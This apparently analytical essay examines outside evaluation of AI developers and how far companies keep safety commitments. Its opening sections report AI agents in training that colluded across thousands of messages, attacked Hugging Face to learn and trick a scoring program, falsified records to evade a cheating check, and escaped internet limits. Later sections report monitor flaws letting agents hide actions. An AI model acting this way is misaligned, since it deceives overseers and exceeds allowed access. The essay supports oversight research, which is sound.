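OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let three researchers investigate the attack on its premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They published their findings on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI released its own report the same day, drawing partly on their work.

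The attorneys general, who relied on press reports, had written about a single agent looking for an answer key. The three researchers found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had been trying tasks that were accidentally impossible to solve, and looked for a way to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal answers as OpenAI had first said.

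The researchers also read the agents' reasoning. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help their "peers". In about 7 per cent of the records the researchers examined, agents had falsified part of the record, always on a small scale, to get past a cheating check that OpenAI had apparently never switched on. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents meant to fool the scoring program, not people. That is only partly reassuring, because people also need accurate records to find out what an agent did.

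OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI itself had asked for the question of whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the planned repairs were adequate. The researchers could therefore explain the agents' actions much better than OpenAI's first account had, but they could not say whether OpenAI could now run such tests safely, which is what the attorneys general wanted to know.

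More access clearly improved the findings. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The researchers had thought a recurring word in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised the work of hundreds of others.

Even so, six days was very little time for about 1,300 long transcripts, so the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI systems. Greenblatt later wrote that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers could not question the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents'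 reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their conclusions, but admitted that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. Few investigators would be so open about this, but the worry is still a weakness because it gives them a reason to soften a finding even if nobody asks them to.

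### Pauses that only the companies could check

On 18 August, while the researchers were finishing their report, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

Four days before the announcement, Anthropic had taken the opposite position, arguing in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards described there. On 31 August, however, it wrote that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The two companies' actions differed less than their descriptions of them.

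Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. He also warned that market pressure and the difficulty of verifying a model's behaviour partly determine how long such efforts last.

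In September OpenAI announced a wider pause. It reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got round its limits on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Nobody outside the company could check how complete the pause was or whether that confidence was justified.

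### The case for working inside

On 12 September, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei proposed addressing this problem through embedded evaluators, coordination among developers on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a developer with access close to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

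OpenAI had supported outside testing of unreleased models since GPT-4, so the new idea was mainly to let testers in earlier and show them more. Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It pointed out that testers who receive only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Such testers also cannot see whether the developer monitors its models properly or how it reacts to a warning. And a model may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it.

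Apollo was hoping for this kind of work itself and has since got some, but its argument holds regardless.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

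The fear is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though the key was only for public models and METR believed it had lost nothing sensitive. But to judge a risk, an evaluator may need information that a company regards as a trade secret. In September evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers signed: control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

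One person told the reporters that Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. The press first described the dispute several days later, so press coverage cannot explain the change. The open letter might explain it, and so might the awkwardness of negotiating against a promise Amodei had made publicly a month earlier.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes how Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR can publish its assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can remove only customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR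 may publicly dispute a removal as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR's tier adds access close to an employee's. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

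Starting new evaluators on short terms makes some sense, since they don't yet know how the company works. But it also makes an evaluator who wants a higher tier depend on the company's opinion of its first report.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is flattering, because bank examiners work for a public authority and the bank cannot send them away. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because most of their time will go on keeping up with its internal documents. He still thought the arrangement was better than having none.

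### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, the day California's attorney general sued it, OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two firms that study how models work and behave, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under a White House accord signed in September. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

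The four assessors have quite different tasks:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working at OpenAI for four months on whether models could secretly act against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports.
- **METR** examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI conceded that this is narrower than METR had proposed. A broader assessment of its monitoring still depends on further agreement.
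- **Transluce** spends six weeks checking how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, but cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses internally.
- **Goodfire** analyses the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI keeps more control over these visits than Anthropic does over METR's. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has selected, though it can suggest names. Apollo can publish what it learns in these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo did win the right to explain these limits publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*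 (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement.

Critics thought OpenAI had retreated. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, complained that the company often approves each member of the outside teams. Mikita Balesni, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said he had asked colleagues why outside auditors still had to negotiate over access that Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer. thezvi was glad OpenAI had invited credible assessors when no one was forcing it to, but concluded that their access was nothing like an employee's. He also noted that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

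That omission matters a great deal in disputes over broken promises. In the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an assessor with access to OpenAI's records could have established how widely staff used the model and what protections were in place. METR's October terms allow it to examine Anthropic's safety practices as well as its models, so METR could in principle settle such a dispute at Anthropic.

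### The White House accord and the dispute over British testing

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the one-page text gives no instructions on how to carry it out. The signatories can therefore choose a friendly evaluator, show it very little and still claim to have complied.

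The accord is voluntary and has no legal penalties, though Trump has called it "morally binding". A company that claimed to follow it while ignoring it might still face a deception claim under state consumer laws. The accord's main effect so far may be to make it harder for signatories to reject outside evaluation in principle. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force went further on security incidents, saying that developers must report those involving their models.

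Governments also test models themselves. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the American testing body CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not use them, but its staff then combined them with another technique, and the attack worked in about half of their attempts.

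The Trump administration had asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models before their release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped this request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented, so the only source for the reversal is one newspaper's report. The request shows that a government can interfere without publishing a rule or giving reasons, even when a developer and an evaluator both want to work together.

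| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the company may withhold | What happens if it breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August | OpenAI | METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models | Any non-public information | The researchers could describe the scope and terms in public |
| Anthropic and METR, October | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Customer data, privileged material and some architecture details | METR can object in public |
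| OpenAI's pilots, November | OpenAI | METR takes no fee; unclear for the others | For Apollo, information with technical, security or property concerns | Apollo can explain the limits in public |
| White House accord, September | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No legal penalty |
| British testing | Each developer decides whether to take part | The British government | Whatever it chooses not to share | No legal penalty |

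### What the evaluators have delivered

Outside evaluators had published several useful reports before anyone promised embedded access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR (2026) also reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Expecting Anthropic to revise that report, METR published a second version of its review alongside the original and explained the differences.

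In a trial at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get past security limits, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

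OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told reporters that its standard practice allows evaluators to disclose major redactions. The trial took place before Altman's promise, which may explain the stricter terms.

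METR's *Updates* lists reviews, published on 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. These continue a series that METR began in 2025, so they don't clearly show what the new access has added. OpenAI's November pilots appear to have produced no public report by early December. If Apollo started on the day of the announcement, its four months would end in mid-March 2027.

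### Inspection by invitation

The evidence so far supports giving outsiders access on technical questions. They corrected OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face, and found flaws in a monitoring system the company relied on. In Beauchamp's terms, this is closure by sound argument. Critics would have had less reason to believe the same findings if the company had reported them itself.

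It matters a great deal whether evaluators can tell the public what they were unable to see. When Wijk and colleagues noticed gaps in their data, OpenAI had a reason to fill them because it knew the evaluators would publicly describe the limits of their work. Readers of the October summary cannot know what is missing from it. Letting evaluators announce a redaction reveals no trade secrets, so refusing to allow it is harder to defend than withholding the information itself.

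Developers still choose their own evaluators. If one evaluator insists on being able to interview any employee and another accepts a list of ten, a developer can hire the second and truthfully announce an independent assessment. Over time, evaluators that make few demands would get the most work and experience. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told The Indian Express that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

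METR has some protection against this because it refuses payment from the companies it assesses and has other funders. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Losing a developer's goodwill would hurt METR less than it would hurt a firm that depends on fees, though METR would still lose its access. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators are also supposed to be independent of the developer, for example by owning no shares in it and taking no funding from it.

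An assessor may have ties to a developer other than shareholdings and fees. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before appointing it as an assessor, and Goodfire turned the offer down.

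## How far companies keep what they promised

None of OpenAI's four outside assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, so outsiders still have to judge that from published documents. Several groups have done this for many companies at once. Because they start from a list of promises, their results are more representative than those drawn only from disputes that reached the news.

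### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

In 2023 the Biden White House got 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

The commitments are loosely worded. One includes "protecting children" without saying from what or how. The researchers therefore broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and judged each of the 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 decisions in all. A company earned a point if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator describes; press reports and leaks did not count.

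Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76 per cent. The team settled the rest by discussion. Two people who each ticked half the boxes at random would agree about half the time, so 76 per cent is decent but not high. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague commitments.

The promise to protect model weights has three indicators. Anthropic's result shows how the scoring works.

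| Indicator | What the researchers found | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the weights in a secure environment | Anthropic described controls that require two people to act together, among other measures to protect the weights | 1 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | Its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions one | 1 |
| Only staff who need the weights can reach them | The policy discusses tools for managing access, but does not specifically say that they restrict access to the weights | 0 |

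Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67 per cent, on this commitment. It may well have restricted access to its weights in 2024, but it lost a point for not saying so precisely enough.

The companies averaged 53 per cent across all 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with four points.

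| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Make AI-generated sound and images traceable | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

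The two figures for model weights come from different parts of the paper. The higher one includes full marks for the software company Palantir, which got them by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Without those marks the average is 17 per cent, which better measures what companies showed they had done.

The top figure of 92 per cent also partly reflects points given for indicators that did not apply. Nvidia's main models produced neither sound nor images, so it received all four points for making such material traceable. Without those indicators, its overall score falls from 50 to 42 per cent.

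### What a zero means

The study's main limitation is that it can't distinguish a company that ignored its promise from one that kept it but published nothing about it, since both can score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had never promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting.

This matters most for model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. The companies earned eight of the 48 available points on evidence. Where they missed points, their security could have been anything from negligent to excellent, so the low score is a reason to ask for proof but does not show that the weights were badly protected.

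A company that promises to report publicly and then publishes nothing has broken its promise, so the 64 per cent average for public reporting is easier to interpret than the other averages. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell those models, but only five earned the point for reporting safety tests.

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because a company can score well by promising what it was going to do anyway. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. The first group had slightly longer to publish, but Wang and colleagues suspect that its business practices already fitted the commitments better.

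A point also doesn't mean that a company's conduct was good overall. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, which makes the scoring consistent but generous to a large company that does many things at once.

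### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by looking for it.

The table combines successive editions of METR's index of frameworks.

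| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework by the Paris summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Only a draft by the summit | xAI, which published a final version in August 2025 |
| In METR's list by March 2025 | Nvidia |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

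Ten of the twenty signatories published their safety frameworks on time, and two more published theirs late. The other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR still counted twelve frameworks that December. Most of the companies that missed the deadline by more than a few months still have not published a framework.

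Two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework almost 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, so it may have given a framework to the European regulator, but that would not fulfil a promise to publish one.

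Checking only whether a company has published a framework is a lenient test. The Midas Project (2025) compared each company's framework with every part of the Seoul promise and reported, eight days after the summit, that most of the original 16 companies had fallen short. Meta was among them even though it had published a framework by then, so whether it kept its promise depends on whether publishing a framework is enough or the contents must also meet the promise's terms.

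In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks on 65 criteria for the non-profit SaferAI. They concluded that the commitments are often too vague for anyone to predict what a company will do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. A company can therefore fulfil the Seoul promise to publish a framework with one so vague that all its later promises are harder to check.

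The Seoul signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute had judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. All four had met the deadline and still have frameworks, but the most demanding part of their Seoul commitment is now much weaker.

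The institute's seven reviewers gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These grades reflect the reviewers' opinions of the companies' safety practices, not how often the companies kept their promises. DeepSeek, for example, never signed the Seoul commitments but still failed. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one reviewer leads Encode, the group behind some of California's AI bills. The institute does acknowledge that it had to assume companies' official reports were true and that it found poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice.

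### A late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google met the Seoul deadline, but within two months it faced criticism over another part of the same document. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, which Google calls a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw this as a breach of both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Google considered the March version experimental and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. Members of the public could already use the experimental version.

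Google published a first, short model card in mid-April. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, Google updated the card on 28 April to mention outside testers but did not name them. PauseAI said that the delay violated the spirit of the Seoul commitments, and that Google had explicitly violated another clause by not disclosing whether governments took part in its tests, even when reporters asked.

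On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter that PauseAI published. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Fortune, 2025) and complained that the card lacked detail on outside testing. They also wanted a timetable for future safety reports, according to TIME.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. It did not admit to being late, but it did answer the question about governments, which it had declined to answer in the spring, so the letter had some effect. The answer was less reassuring than it sounded, because Google had not given the institute access before the release.

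Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It published the model card on launch day, named several outside testers and said the British institute had received early access. This was most of what the parliamentarians had asked for, although Google appears not to have published the general timetable they wanted.

The letter may have helped, but California's governor had signed SB 53 seven weeks before that launch, so Google would soon have had to report on time even if nobody had complained. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro ended with better conduct by Google but no admission or agreement, and nobody can say exactly which pressure produced the improvement.

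### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. The company promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured up to then to this work over four years.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had struggled to get computing power. Press reports that month, based on unnamed sources, said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and had never delivered the promised 20 per cent. US senators asked the company that summer whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI answered that it had always meant the 20 per cent for safety work across the company, not for one team.

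OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounds because it covered 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units by then. It would have to give safety research 20 units in total, or an average of five a year. If the company used 1,000 units in 2026, that year's five units would be 0.5 per cent of its computing power, whereas many people who heard "20 per cent" probably imagined 200 units.

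OpenAI appears never to have published figures showing how much it has delivered. The four years end in July 2027, so it could still claim to be on schedule. But it has not said which work counts as safety research or how it measures the total, and outsiders would need to know both to test the claim.

Unlike the earlier cases, this dispute ended only because people stopped raising it. OpenAI did not reverse anything or rewrite the pledge, and no court or regulator ruled on it. No official has the job of asking about the pledge, whereas California's attorney general can ask questions under the undertakings of October 2025.

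OpenAI gave way quickly in the dispute over its departure terms, which broke out in the same week of May 2024, because it lost little by doing so. By contrast, the pledge on computing power would have been expensive to keep, and the team with the most reason to demand it no longer existed.

### Why attention moves on

Unkept promises are easy to forget. Journalists need something new to report, and a company still not keeping a promise is rarely news. The people who know most about a dispute change jobs. Watchdog groups have small staffs and move on to the next release, which often makes the disputed model obsolete. Vague promises are especially easy to forget because there is no date on which they are clearly broken.

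A company that expects criticism to fade can wait. Suppose that keeping a promise would cost it $60 million, while refusing would cost it $10 million in lost goodwill in the first month and half as much each month as the month before. The losses from refusing approach $20 million, so the company will not keep the promise. If critics can revive the story three times, with as much damage each time, the losses rise to almost $80 million and keeping the promise becomes cheaper. In practice, a repeated complaint probably does less damage than a new one, unless something has happened in between.

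Fixed dates help critics because they create occasions to check whether a company has kept its promise. Reporters could count the published safety frameworks at the time of the Paris summit, and they can look for a model card whenever Google releases a new Gemini model. OpenAI's pledge has had no comparable date so far.

The trackers that record companies' promises can also lapse. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, ran two of the most detailed ones, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that he had last updated both in September 2025. SaferAI was still updating its ratings in July 2026, but a tracker that depends on one person or one grant can stop being updated before an old promise falls due.

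To show that a dispute has faded, a researcher would have to establish that the critics' demand remains unmet, that no decision, agreement or new text has dealt with it, and that almost nobody has mentioned it for a set period, such as six months. Falling press coverage alone is not enough, because coverage also falls when a dispute is resolved. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex may qualify, unless California's attorney general is still investigating in private. The dispute over Google's late card does not, because the company later did most of what its critics wanted.

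The researcher should then check the company's conduct again, since silence may mean that the company has started to keep its promise without announcing it or has dropped the promise because nobody was watching. The researcher may be able to find out which by asking the company or consulting a former employee's account or an archived web page.

### How to measure this better

A better study would begin before anyone knew which promises would cause trouble. Researchers would record every safety commitment from a fixed group of developers on the day it appeared, whether or not anyone criticised it. For each one, they would archive a copy and note the deadline and what evidence would show that the company had kept it. They would still count older promises after a company replaced them with new ones.

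They would then check each promise at fixed intervals, for example after six, 12 and 24 months. Two people would separately code the result as kept on time, kept late, formally changed, broken or impossible to tell. The last category would fix the main weakness of the White House study. If a company had kept 50 of 100 promises and broken 20, and the other 30 were impossible to tell, its true rate would lie between 50 and 80 per cent, but a single score would show only the 50.

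*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its safety framework, and argues for independent reviewers who would check. Giving these reviewers access to the company would reduce the uncertainty. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had committed to commissioning such reviews. A reviewer could confirm, for instance, that a developer restricts access to its model weights, without publishing security details that would help a thief. But companies that agree to a review are probably more confident of passing, so their results would not represent other companies.

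The study would also need complaints that won no concessions, since the well-known reversals are a biased sample. Researchers could collect complaints from watchdog groups' reports, open letters and legislators' letters on the day they appear, before anyone knows whether the company will respond. They would code each complaint's outcome at the same intervals, even if the company never replied.

Critics mostly complain about promises that companies are already failing to keep, so even with a complete list, researchers testing whether complaints work would need to compare overdue promises that drew a complaint with overdue promises that did not. Suppose that 60 promises are overdue after six months, and critics have complained about half of them. If companies keep 12 of those 30 within the next six months, and only six of the other 30, complaints may have doubled the rate from 20 to 40 per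 cent. Critics might still have picked the promises that were easiest to keep, so the researchers would also have to record how hard each one was to keep.
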